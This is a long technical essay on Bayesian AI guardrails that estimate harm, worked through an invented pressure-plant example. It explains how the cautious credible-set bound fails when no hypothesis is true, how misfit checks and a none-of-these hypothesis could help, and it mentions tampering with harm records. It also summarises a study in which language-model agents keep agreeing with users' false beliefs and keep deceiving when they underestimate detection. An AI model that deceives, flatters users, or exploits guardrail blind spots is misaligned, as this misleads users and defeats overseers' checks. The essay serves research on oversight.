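# What an AI guardrail should do when none of its hypotheses fits the observations

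## How a cautious harm estimator works and why it overlooks poor fit

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that allows or blocks each action an AI system proposes. The simplest guardrails compare the action with a list of forbidden ones. More ambitious guardrails estimate the probability that the action will lead to harm in the current situation, and block it when the estimate is too high. Nobody knows the true probability, because it depends on how the world works, and the observations so far usually fit more than one hypothesis about that.

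*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a cautious way to estimate harm with a committee of wise members, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on how dangerous an action is, the right member may be outvoted, so the cautious choice is to adopt the most pessimistic member's estimate, which cannot be lower than the right member's. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so most of the remaining work is deciding which ones to include.

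The cautious estimator depends on at least one of its hypotheses being right. If none is, even the most pessimistic hypothesis is wrong, and the estimate may be far below the true probability of harm. The procedure does not flag this when it happens.

### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

In an invented example, an AI agent runs a plant and proposes to raise the pressure. The guardrail has three hypotheses, A, B and C, about the state of the equipment. A hypothesis (also called a "theory" in the literature) is a possible account of how the world works. It must be definite enough to give a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every action. Here the only observation is whether a sensor gives a warning in a given hour.

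Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before any observations. The three priors are equal, so each is one third. Then six warnings come in 20 hours. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to what then happened. For C, which predicts a warning in 5% of hours, a particular run of six hours with warnings and fourteen without has the likelihood 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹. For B the same sum comes to 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and for A to 8.7 × 10⁻¹³. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the observations:

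posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

The division makes the posteriors add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Hours with a warning | Harm from raising the pressure | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.0005 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| B | 2% | 0.0008 | 33.3% | 0.63% |
| C | 5% | 0.001 | 33.3% | 99.4% |

The guardrail also needs a harm limit, the highest estimated probability of harm at which it still allows an action. Suppose harm causes a loss of 100 units, and refusing an action causes a loss of 1 unit from lost production. Allowing an action whose harm probability is p causes an average loss of 100 × p, which is less than 1 when p is below 0.01. So the harm limit is 0.01.

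### The credible set and the harm bound

One option is to average the three harm probabilities, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior, but a true hypothesis with a low posterior would barely affect the result. Another is to take the highest harm probability from any hypothesis. But a rich enough set of hypotheses contains an absurd one under which every action ends in disaster, so the guardrail would block everything.

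The credible set lies between the two. The estimator ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability, highest first. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α (alpha) times the combined posterior of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the set contains only the top hypothesis. Lower values admit more, but the set stays finite as long as α is above zero. The harm bound is the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set gives to the action.

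This method comes from work on imitation learning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator while acting. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in the credible set assigns to the demonstrator choosing it. With the remaining probability, it lets the human choose. The guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any model in its credible set assigns.

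In their main theorem, Bengio and colleagues show how small α must be for the harm bound to be reliable. Let δ (delta) be the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the harm bound equals or exceeds the true probability of harm, for every action and at all times. If the designer picks δ = 0.05, the chance that the bound ever fails is at most 5% over the whole run, however long it lasts. The theorem does not require the observations to be independent draws from a fixed source, so it can apply in a plant where the agent's own actions change what the sensor measures.

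The same paper proves two weaker results along the way. For independent draws from a fixed source, it is eventually enough to use only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. But the theorem doesn't say how many observations are needed, so an operator could not tell when to start trusting the rule. For the general case, a looser bound is the highest such product divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the plant, with δ = 0.05, that turns 0.001 into about 0.06. This would block the action, but it would also have blocked it before the first warning, when the figure was 0.02. In other cases the bound exceeds 1 and carries no information.

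Using the credible set gives a different result for the plant. For δ = 0.05 and a prior of one third, α must be below about 0.0167, so we use 0.01. After the six warnings, B's posterior of 0.63% is too low for B to be included, and A's is lower still. The set contains only C, so the harm bound is 0.001, which is a tenth of the threshold, and the action is allowed.

C, however, explains the warnings very badly, and its posterior is 99.4% only because A and B do worse. C predicts one warning in 20 hours on average, and under C the chance of six or more is about one in three thousand. An engineer who saw that would suspect that C leaves out something happening in the plant.

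The division in Bayes' rule removes information about how well the hypotheses fit in absolute terms. If all three likelihoods were a million times smaller, the denominator would shrink by the same factor and every posterior would be unchanged. The division preserves only the ratios between hypotheses, so C would still beat B by about 158 to 1. Since α works on posteriors, C's absolute fit has no effect on the credible set either.

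The warnings do not raise the harm bound at all. Before any observations, all three hypotheses were in the credible set and the bound was 0.001, C's figure. After six warnings it is still 0.001, and it would be the same after twenty warnings in 20 hours, because no hypothesis in the set has a higher figure. No number of readings from this sensor would therefore lead the guardrail to block the action.

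### Why the bound holds when the truth is in the set

The proof is short, and it is worth following because the premise enters at one identifiable step.

Let W be one divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis, so W is high when the truth looks implausible. Each new observation multiplies W by a ratio. The numerator is the observation's average probability under all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, and the denominator is its probability under the true hypothesis. A misleading observation raises W. But observations are drawn from the true hypothesis, so averaging over the possible next observations weights each ratio by its own denominator, which cancels. This leaves the total probability that the weighted hypotheses assign to the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. The expected next value of W is therefore never above its current value, which makes W a supermartingale.

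For example, suppose C is true. W starts at 3. The probability of a warning in the first hour is 0.0267 under the three hypotheses combined and 0.05 under C, so a warning would lower W to 1.6, and a quiet hour would raise it to 3.074. The average of these two values, weighted by C's probabilities, is still 3.

The second ingredient is a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity cannot go negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. A buyer who cannot expect a profit has at most a one-in-twenty chance of multiplying their money by twenty. In the plant, W starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 5%. Equivalently, with probability at least 95%, the posterior of the truth never falls as low as one sixtieth, or 0.0167.

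With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that bound, the true hypothesis then always has a posterior of at least α. This is enough to keep it in the credible set, because the combined posterior of any group of hypotheses is at most 1. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore at least as high as the one given by the true hypothesis.

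The paper also shows that the first half of this argument can hardly be strengthened. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ that observation occurs, and the true hypothesis's posterior falls to roughly δ times its prior. Later evidence can't raise it again, because both hypotheses predict that evidence equally well. A designer therefore can't count on the true hypothesis recovering, and α has to be small enough to keep it under consideration even when its posterior is at its lowest.

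The terms in the average cancel only if the observations come from one of the hypotheses in the set. If they come from anywhere else, W can grow without limit. If the truth has a prior of zero, W is one divided by zero, which is undefined, so the argument does not apply.

### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when it does not contain the truth. The argument that a guardrail can avoid this relies on making the set enormous. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this line of work, proposes to let hypotheses be computer programs of any size and form, with a higher prior for shorter ones. He is confident that this set includes a correct explanation, "at least one conceivable by a human". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson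 and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, more elaborate design that keeps the premise on similar grounds. It requires the class of hypotheses to contain a correct model, and it states its safety result relative to the posterior, not to the truth.

The qualification about what a human can conceive is a large concession. The theorem requires the hypothesis that generates the observations, not just the best hypothesis anyone could think of, which in the plant may well be C.

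A positive prior is also not quite enough, because the designer has to choose α below δ times that prior without knowing which hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues say of their imitation program that α should be a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, and that somebody will have to estimate that prior. This is easy with a few hypotheses but not with all programs. If the prior halves with each additional bit of program length, a true program of 1,000 bits (a very short one) has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would need some 300 zeros after the decimal point. With α that small, the credible set includes a vast number of strange hypotheses, some of which will predict harm from nearly any action. A low α already made the guardrail reject almost every action in a small simulation from the same paper as the theorem.

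No computer can run all programs, so a real guardrail would consult a limited number of hypotheses that a neural network proposes. Bengio is not very worried about most of the errors such a network can make. He would handle slightly wrong probabilities with margins. If the network rates wrong hypotheses as plausible, the guardrail becomes too cautious, which is a drawback but not a danger. He calls plausible hypotheses that the network fails to propose "the really serious danger". They are also hard to find, since the network gives them so little probability that sampling from it will not turn them up.

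His remedies are to search more widely than the network's own estimates suggest and to make sure the network can express every theory in the human record. If that worked, the guardrail would miss only what people have also missed. This would help the plant if its fault is described in the engineering literature and the network can be made to consider it. It would help less with an AI system that does new things in new settings.

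### Where the posterior goes without the truth

Posterior probabilities always add up to one, so they must be divided among the hypotheses even when none of them fits. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), the statistician Berk was the first to study which hypotheses receive the probability, in 1966. The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is how much higher, on average, the log probability of an observation is under the true distribution than under the hypothesis. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

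Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for independent observations and a very broad class of models that the posterior gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which this result requires assumptions beyond the usual ones. With a few simple hypotheses like those in the plant, the posterior should still gather near the closest ones.

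Suppose that a fault which none of the three hypotheses describes causes warnings in 30% of hours. C is then 0.32 nats per hour from the truth, B is 0.58 and A is 0.78. The gap between B and C is about 0.25 nats, so each hour multiplies the odds for C against B by about 1.29 on average. After 20 hours the odds are 158 to 1. More data will only push C's probability closer to 100%.

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses about it. One gives heads a probability p above one half, and the other gives tails the same probability. Each toss moves the odds one step up or down, and the posterior of each hypothesis swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.01, six more heads than tails removes the second hypothesis from the credible set, and six more tails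 than heads removes the first. If the two disagreed about harm, the harm bound would keep jumping between their figures even though nothing in the world had changed.

This matters because the hypothesis whose predictions come closest may still be badly wrong about harm. The divergence concerns only what the guardrail observes, which may not include harm. For example, a hypothesis D might, like C, predict warnings in 5% of hours, but under D the vessel has corroded and raising the pressure causes harm with probability 0.5. No sequence of warnings can distinguish C from D, because their divergence from each other is zero, even though their harm probabilities differ by a factor of 500.

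Bengio and colleagues discuss a pair of this kind. On one hypothesis the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and on the other it means that somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the two predict the same data, so the odds between them stay at their prior values. For a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harmful. This protection covers only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If D had been included, it would share the posterior with C and the harm bound would be 0.5, but with D absent the bound is 0.001.

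Even direct observations of harm can turn a safe decision into an unsafe one. Suppose that a sister plant raises its pressure every hour and reports whether harm follows, and that the true probability of harm is 0.02, twice the limit. Add a hypothesis E that has this probability exactly right but predicts warnings in only 2% of hours. For simplicity, assume that warnings and harm are independent. Each hour, C loses about 0.04 nats to E because its harm figure is wrong, but gains 0.25 because its warning figure is less inaccurate than E's. At first E is in the credible set, so the harm bound is 0.02 and the guardrail blocks the action. After roughly a day of data, E has usually dropped out, the bound has fallen to 0.001, and the guardrail allows the action. This happens because warnings are common and harm is rare, so the posterior depends more on how well each hypothesis predicts warnings.

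### The objection that there is no fallback

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned 2026 note, states the objection most bluntly. If the set of hypotheses does not include the true one, the theorem guarantees nothing, and there is "no approximately-correct fallback, no graceful degradation". The note has no authority beyond its argument, and the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models. But its claim about the theorem is correct, as readers can check against the proof.

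The proof can be extended slightly beyond the cases covered in the note. Suppose the set contains a near miss, a hypothesis at least as pessimistic about harm as the truth, and the truth never gives an observation more than c times the probability the near miss gave it. Then the expected value of W for the near miss grows by at most a factor of c per observation, and the original argument still works over a fixed number of observations if α is divided by c raised to that number. When the true warning rate is 30% and the rate under the near miss is 29%, c is about 1.034. Over 20 hours α must be halved, which is tolerable, but over 1,000 hours it must be divided by more than 10¹⁴. These are worst cases, but for C, where c is 6, even 20 hours require dividing α by more than 10¹⁵, and C is also not pessimistic enough about harm. The guarantee can therefore weaken without failing completely when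 a hypothesis is very nearly right and the run is short.

The paper doesn't provide a fallback, but it remarks that its result for independent data carries over to a misspecified set of hypotheses if the truth is replaced by the hypotheses closest to it. This is correct about where the posterior goes. For harm, however, the result bounds only the probability that the closest hypothesis gives. In the plant example, that probability is C's 0.001, which is the number in doubt.

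Their list of open problems comes closer to addressing the difficulty. They suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use when they imagine what might go wrong before a dangerous decision. They hope such work could remove the need for a positive prior on a fully correct model. For the plant, a partial hypothesis might be only that a run of warnings like this one tends to precede a rupture, with no claim about the rest of the plant. They also ask how to correct conservatively for errors in a learned estimate and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in it. Those errors come from approximating the posterior, and a perfect posterior over A, B and C would still give 0.001. A third question, how to keep the guardrail from grossly overestimating harm, concerns the opposite error. All three are research questions, and none of them gives the guardrail a way to notice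 that its hypotheses have failed.

The 2026 note also claims that the premise is circular, because verifying that the set contains an adequate model of the world, at the level of detail that matters for harm, would require solving the problem the guardrail was meant to solve. This seems right about proving that the premise holds, but evidence that it fails is much easier to get. The guardrail already has the numbers to calculate that six or more warnings have a probability of 0.0003 under C, and nobody needs to know what is wrong with the plant to do so. Such evidence can show that the premise fails, but not that it holds. If there had been a single warning in 20 hours, C would have fitted well, but so would D, in which the vessel is corroded and the probability of harm is 0.5.

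## What it means for every hypothesis to fit poorly

The figure of 0.0003 measures absolute fit, which the posterior leaves out. It is how often the plant would produce 20 hours like these if C were true. The posterior ranks A, B and C only by relative fit, meaning how well each explains the warnings compared with the others. A misfit signal measures how badly even the best available hypothesis explains the observations in absolute terms.

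*Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine* (2012) separates the same two questions and calls them model selection and goodness of fit. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) draws the same distinction for AI systems that predict the behaviour of other agents. If C were a guardrail's only hypothesis, the guardrail would give C a posterior of 100% whatever the sensor readings were.

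A low likelihood alone doesn't show that a hypothesis fits poorly. There are about a million possible runs of 20 readings, so even the true hypothesis would give the observed run a low probability. C gave it a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, but a hypothesis with a warning rate of exactly 30% would have given it only 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. To judge whether C fits poorly, the guardrail has to compare the observed run with the runs C would usually produce.

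A posterior predictive check uses simulation to measure how well the hypotheses fit the observations. The guardrail picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, simulates 20 hours under it and counts the warnings. It repeats this many thousands of times. The result is the share of simulated runs with at least as many warnings as the real one. In the plant, the guardrail almost always picks C, and about one simulated run in 3,000 contains six or more warnings, so the result is 0.0003. A low result means poor fit, but a true hypothesis also produces strange data now and then, so any threshold will cause some false alarms.

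The check can count against C even if no rival does better. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare this with physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies revealed problems with Newtonian theory before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. The check also does not require a none-of-these hypothesis, an added hypothesis that all the others are wrong.

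### Conditions that resemble misfit

Hypotheses can fit well and still give very different harm estimates, as C and D (the corroded vessel) do after a single warning in 20 hours. The probability of at least one warning is 0.64 under either hypothesis, so there is no sign of misfit. The guardrail doesn't need one if both hypotheses are in the credible set, because the harm bound already blocks the action. In the original example, by contrast, A, B and C all fit badly, but their harm estimates are all 0.001 or less. A guardrail that judged its uncertainty by the spread of those estimates would be very confident.

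Observations can also be hard to predict because the world is random, even when a hypothesis is true. Suppose another sensor gives a warning in half of all hours, at random, and hypothesis N describes it exactly. Surprise here is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. N's surprise averages 0.69 nats per hour, and more data won't reduce it. A hypothesis's average surprise is the world's own randomness plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth. With a true warning rate of 30%, C's surprise averages 0.93 nats per hour, of which 0.61 is randomness and 0.32 is divergence. The guardrail can measure only the total, but it can compare that total with the average surprise each hypothesis predicts for itself. N's average is about the 0.69 it predicts, whereas C predicts 0.20 and averaged 0.93 over the 20 observed hours.

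Sometimes the misfit is real but unrelated to harm. For example, a loose connector might trigger warnings in 30% of hours while the equipment is exactly as C describes. The check gives the same 0.0003, but the true probability of harm is still 0.001, and every refusal needlessly loses a unit of production.

Such cases are hard to avoid in long runs. If the true warning rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, about two and a half years of hourly readings would typically bring the check down to 0.0003 as well. Gelman and Shalizi quote a statisticians' saying that the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of misfit, is ultimately a measure of sample size. They ask only that a model resemble the world closely "in the respects which matter to us". *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the most important questions. For the plant,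 this means testing the hypotheses' predictions about strain in the vessel wall before their predictions about every sensor on the site.

This is good advice, but to call a mismatch irrelevant, someone has to know how the sensor relates to harm, and the hypotheses may be wrong about that relationship. A slight mismatch can also lead to a large error. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) constructs a special case in which a learner has two kinds of explanation for her results, one blaming herself and one blaming circumstances. An arbitrarily small misspecification can abruptly change her long-run beliefs, even though the best-fitting explanations stay the same.

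### A missing hypothesis or an unsampled one

The true hypothesis may also be in the set but never evaluated, because a real guardrail evaluates only the hypotheses its neural network proposes. Suppose that under hypothesis G, a sticking relief valve causes warnings in 30% of hours and gives a 0.2 probability of harm if the pressure rises. If the network never proposes G, A, B and C all fit badly, just as they would if G were not in the set. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide to fitting models by simulation, explains that a failed predictive check is similarly ambiguous, since the model may be wrong or the network estimating the posterior may have had too little training data. Passing the check is ambiguous too, because an estimate that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting value may pass perfectly.

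Searching for more hypotheses is the sensible first response, because it has little downside while the action is on hold and, if it succeeds, it corrects the harm estimate. G makes the 20 hours about 650 times more likely than C does. Even if G's prior were a hundredth of C's, G would get about 87% of the posterior as soon as the network proposed it. The harm bound would rise from 0.001 to 0.2, and the guardrail would block the action for a reason that an engineer could inspect.

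It is less clear how much the failed check helps the search. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that it may offer little guidance on how to build a better model. Gelman and Shalizi report more success with graphs. Gelman studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures, starting from the usual assumption that it shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the redrawn legislatures followed a line with a different slope, and the revised model showed that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party. A network that is told which hours had warnings, and what the plant was doing at the time, has more information than one given only the number 0.0003.

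The search can also go on too long. If hypotheses are computer programs, one of them lists the 20 readings and otherwise copies C, so it gives the observed run a probability of 1. If it is 20 bits longer than C, and the prior halves with each bit, it ends up about 125 times as probable as C. The misfit disappears, but the predictions about the next hour and about harm are still the same as C's. A program as short as C with the correct 30% rate would still be about five times as probable as the list, so the danger is greatest when the true hypothesis is missing.

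Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that drops its current model when a rival explains the data better by a fixed factor, L. With an unlimited number of rivals, overfitting can displace even the true model. With a limited number, her results hold again if L is high enough. By Ville's result, the chance that a particular false rival ever explains the data L times better than the truth is at most 1 in L. To keep the chance of dropping the true model to 5% with 1,000 rivals, L has to be 20,000 by this bound. G, which explains the data 650 times better than C after 20 hours, would typically reach 20,000 after about 31. This calculation assumes that somebody fixed the list of rivals in advance. A network that writes hypotheses after seeing the data could have written many others, and those count towards the 1,000 too.

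It is simpler to test a new hypothesis only on readings that arrive after the network proposes it. The program that lists the old readings then does as badly as C, and the search can stop when a new hypothesis passes.

Deciding when to stop searching is harder. One way is to simulate readings from hypotheses known to be in the set and count how often the network finds them. Suppose it finds nine in ten, and that before the search the true hypothesis was equally likely to be missing from the set or in it but not yet sampled. After a failed search, the probability that it is in the set but unsampled is about 9%, so the guardrail should stop looking and treat it as missing. That figure is probably too low, because the hypotheses people think to simulate are also the ones a network finds most easily. Bengio's most serious worry was about the hypotheses the network does not find.

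### When wrong hypotheses fit well

Misfit can stay low even when every hypothesis is wrong. Hypothesis F keeps C's harm figure of 0.001 but lets the warning rate take whatever value fits best, so no number of warnings would count as misfit. After six warnings in 20 hours, the best-fitting rate is about 30%, which gives six or more warnings a probability of 0.58. After fifteen warnings, the rate would be about 75%, and the probability of fifteen or more would be 0.62.

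This happens because a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. According to *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024), the results therefore tend to cluster around 0.5. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) adds that a check may be less able to find a conflict when the quantity it tests is tied to one of the model's parameters, as the number of warnings is here. Testing another quantity, such as the timing of the warnings, can help. If the six warnings came in six successive hours, F would fail, because at any constant rate only 15 of the 38,760 equally likely ways to place six warnings in 20 hours put them in successive hours, a probability of about 0.0004. But an even more flexible hypothesis could fit that pattern too.

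New readings would show that some of these hypotheses are wrong, but not when the agent's own behaviour determines which readings arrive. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyse decision makers whose hypotheses exclude the truth and who learn from the results of their own choices. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each decision maker chooses what is best given their beliefs, and believes only the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. The divergence weights each action by how often the decision maker takes it. Untried actions therefore have no weight, and a hypothesis that is right about the actions taken has zero divergence, whatever it predicts about the others. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

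One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is actually independent of the last, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever she does, but she credits her criticism. Her estimates exactly match the average change after criticism and after praise, so checking those averages would find nothing wrong. Her model also implies that, among the students she criticises, those who did better the first time will do better the second time. Checking this would reveal the error, because it is false.

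*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI. It models an agent that can agree with a user's false belief or correct it, after which the user either approves or does not. Each of the agent's hypotheses is defined by a single number, θ (theta). Users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so no hypothesis allows them to approve of both most of the time. Suppose users actually approve of agreement 70% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees will learn that θ is 0.7. This value correctly predicts how often users approve of agreement, so the agent observes no misfit, however long it continues. But the agent also expects users to approve of only 30% of corrections, so it never makes one.

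Occasional corrections would reveal the mistake if someone looked at them separately. After 1,000 agreements and ten corrections, the agent expects about 703 approvals in total and gets about 709, a difference well within ordinary variation. But under its hypothesis, the probability of nine or more approvals for the ten corrections alone is about 0.00014.

The paper also describes a trap that a misfit signal would detect. The agent can take a safe reward of 10 or try to deceive, which gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if somebody detects it. Deception is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 0.45. Suppose that probability is really 0.8, but the agent's hypotheses allow at most 0.1. The agent settles on 0.1 and keeps deceiving. But under that hypothesis, the chance of eight or more detections in ten attempts is about four in ten million.

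Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models, all since superseded, and showed each model a record of its last ten interactions. When users tended to approve of both answers, the models often got stuck agreeing, as the theory predicts. The short record may have contributed, since after ten agreements in a row it contains no corrections to learn from. In the deception game, models given an overconfident outlook by a prompt kept deceiving almost every time, even as detection became nearly certain. This is weaker evidence, because the models may have been following the prompt. Neither experiment tested a misfit signal.

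Ba finds that extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to last than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out and see nothing to change their minds, while optimists trade and gradually learn. A guardrail faces a similar problem because it learns mostly from the actions it allows. If it wrongly blocks every rise in pressure, it will never observe a safe one. If it wrongly allows them, it will eventually get evidence of its mistake, but only after the harm it was meant to prevent has happened.

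### What misfit reveals about harm

In the plant, the warnings came at normal pressure, and all the harm figures are extrapolations to higher pressure. The guardrail can infer from the poor fit that C is wrong about something, so it has less reason to trust C's figure of 0.001. But it can't infer a better figure, or even whether 0.001 is too low. If a loose connector caused the warnings, the true figure is still 0.001. If the cause was a sticking valve, the figure is 0.2, and if it was a leak that releases pressure early, the figure could be lower than 0.001. Gelman and Shalizi write that the effect of misspecification on the quantities of interest can range "from non-existent to profound". Any rule that converts a result of 0.0003 into a particular harm figure has to assume how the two are related.

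Good fit is reassuring only to the extent that the check would probably have failed if something were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property severity. Suppose the guardrail reacts to five or more warnings in 20 hours, which C produces about once in 390 runs. A fault that causes warnings in 30% of hours would produce fewer than five with a probability of 24%, so a run with fewer than five warnings cuts the odds of that fault against C to about a quarter of what they were. It doesn't change the odds of corrosion, because C and D predict the same warnings.

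## Building doubt about all the hypotheses into the model

The figure of 0.0003 comes from a check outside Bayes' rule, so someone still has to decide how the guardrail should respond to it. A designer can instead change the model so that ordinary updating responds to the misfit, by adding either a hypothesis that all the others are wrong or a variable for how far to trust their predictions.

### A hypothesis that all the others are wrong

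A none-of-these hypothesis covers explanations that nobody has thought of, so its predictions should be vague and its estimate of harm pessimistic. For the plant, every warning rate from 0 to 1 might be equally likely under this hypothesis, and the probability of harm from raising the pressure might be 0.1, a hundred times the probability under C.

Under the none-of-these hypothesis, every number of warnings from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so six warnings have a probability of 1 in 21. Those six can fall in 38,760 equally likely sets of hours, so the observed run has a likelihood of 1 ÷ (21 × 38,760), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 160 times its likelihood under C. But a vague hypothesis fits less well than a definite one when the definite one is right. If there had been a single warning in 20 hours, the likelihood under the none-of-these hypothesis would have been about an eighth of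 that under C.

Suppose the none-of-these hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, and A, B and C share the rest equally. Prior times likelihood is 1.23 × 10⁻⁹ for the none-of-these hypothesis and 2.55 × 10⁻⁹ for the other three combined, so its posterior is 1.23 ÷ (1.23 + 2.55), or about 32%. The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is roughly 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.001, or 0.033. This exceeds the harm limit of 0.01, so the guardrail refuses the action.

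If the prior is 0.00001 instead, the same six warnings give a posterior of about 0.5% and an average harm of about 0.0015, so the guardrail allows the action. The decision depends on the prior, which the designer had little basis for choosing.

The prior matters less if the misfit continues. With the smaller prior, the average harm passes the limit at eight warnings in 20 hours instead of six. If the true warning rate is 30%, dividing the prior by a hundred delays the refusal by about 15 hours on average. That may be acceptable for a slow fault, but not if the agent is about to raise the pressure. A designer can't choose a high prior just to be safe, because at 0.1 the average harm would be over the limit before the first reading, and the guardrail would refuse the action from the start.

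### What the credible set does with it

These calculations average the harm figures, whereas the cautious estimator takes the highest figure in the credible set. With α at 0.01 and a prior of 0.001, the two methods behave very differently:

| Warnings in 20 hours | Posterior of the none-of-these hypothesis | Average harm | Harm bound from the credible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
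| 4 | 1.0% | 0.0020 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.0068 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.033 | 0.1 |

The average rises gradually and passes the limit at the sixth warning. The credible set excludes the none-of-these hypothesis until its posterior reaches about 1%, then uses its harm figure in full. The fourth warning therefore multiplies the harm bound by a hundred, and the fifth and sixth don't change it. If C is true, about one 20-hour run in 63 has four or more warnings, compared with one in 3,000 for six or more, so the credible set would cause many more false alarms than the average. With the smaller prior of 0.00001, the hypothesis stays outside the set even after six warnings, and the bound remains at 0.001.

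Adding the none-of-these hypothesis partly restores the guarantee that fails when the truth is missing. If the true warning rate is 30%, any run of 20 readings is at most about four times as probable under that rate as under the none-of-these hypothesis. The same comparison with C can give a ratio above 10¹⁵. By the near-miss argument, if the true probability of harm is at most 0.1, the bound therefore still holds over 20 hours when the designer divides α by four, or over 1,000 hours when the designer divides it by about 28.

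For this guarantee to hold with a 5% chance of failure and a prior of 0.001, α must be below 0.00005, even before dividing by four. The none-of-these hypothesis then starts inside the credible set, so the harm bound is 0.1 before the first reading and the guardrail blocks every rise in pressure. At α = 0.00005, the hypothesis would drop out after about six weeks of hourly readings at exactly C's 5% rate. A designer therefore has to accept weeks of refusals at the start or use the hypothesis as a switch without the guarantee.

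### The likelihood of an unknown theory

The 32% depends on a made-up likelihood. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reprints an exchange about this problem between the statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage. Barnard asked whether it matters that probabilities require a complete list of hypotheses. Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else", but admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is likely to be "particularly vague".

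In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) ask how anyone can state the probability of an observation under a theory without knowing what the theory is. Some philosophers avoid the question by giving unknown theories so little prior probability that it seems safe to leave them out. Fitelson and Thomason use a hypothetical urn to show that leaving them out can be a serious mistake.

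In the paper's example, an urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and coin flips have decided which of 26 theories, A to Z, describes its contents. Theory A has a prior of about one half, B about a quarter, and so on, halving down to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for Z. Every ball is labelled "Z" if theory Z is true, and exactly one is under any other theory. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is labelled "Z". The posterior of theory A should fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ (the paper gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). But a calculation that leaves out the last few theories, because their combined prior is under one in a million, keeps A at one half.

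They conclude that leaving out improbable theories is safe only if a known theory makes the observation reasonably probable or no omitted theory makes it very probable. After one warning in 20 hours, C meets the first condition, and the probability of the none-of-these hypothesis falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. After six warnings, C no longer meets it, and nobody can check the second condition for theories that nobody has thought of. So doubt about all the hypotheses matters most when the misfit is high, which is also when the amount of doubt is hardest to calculate.

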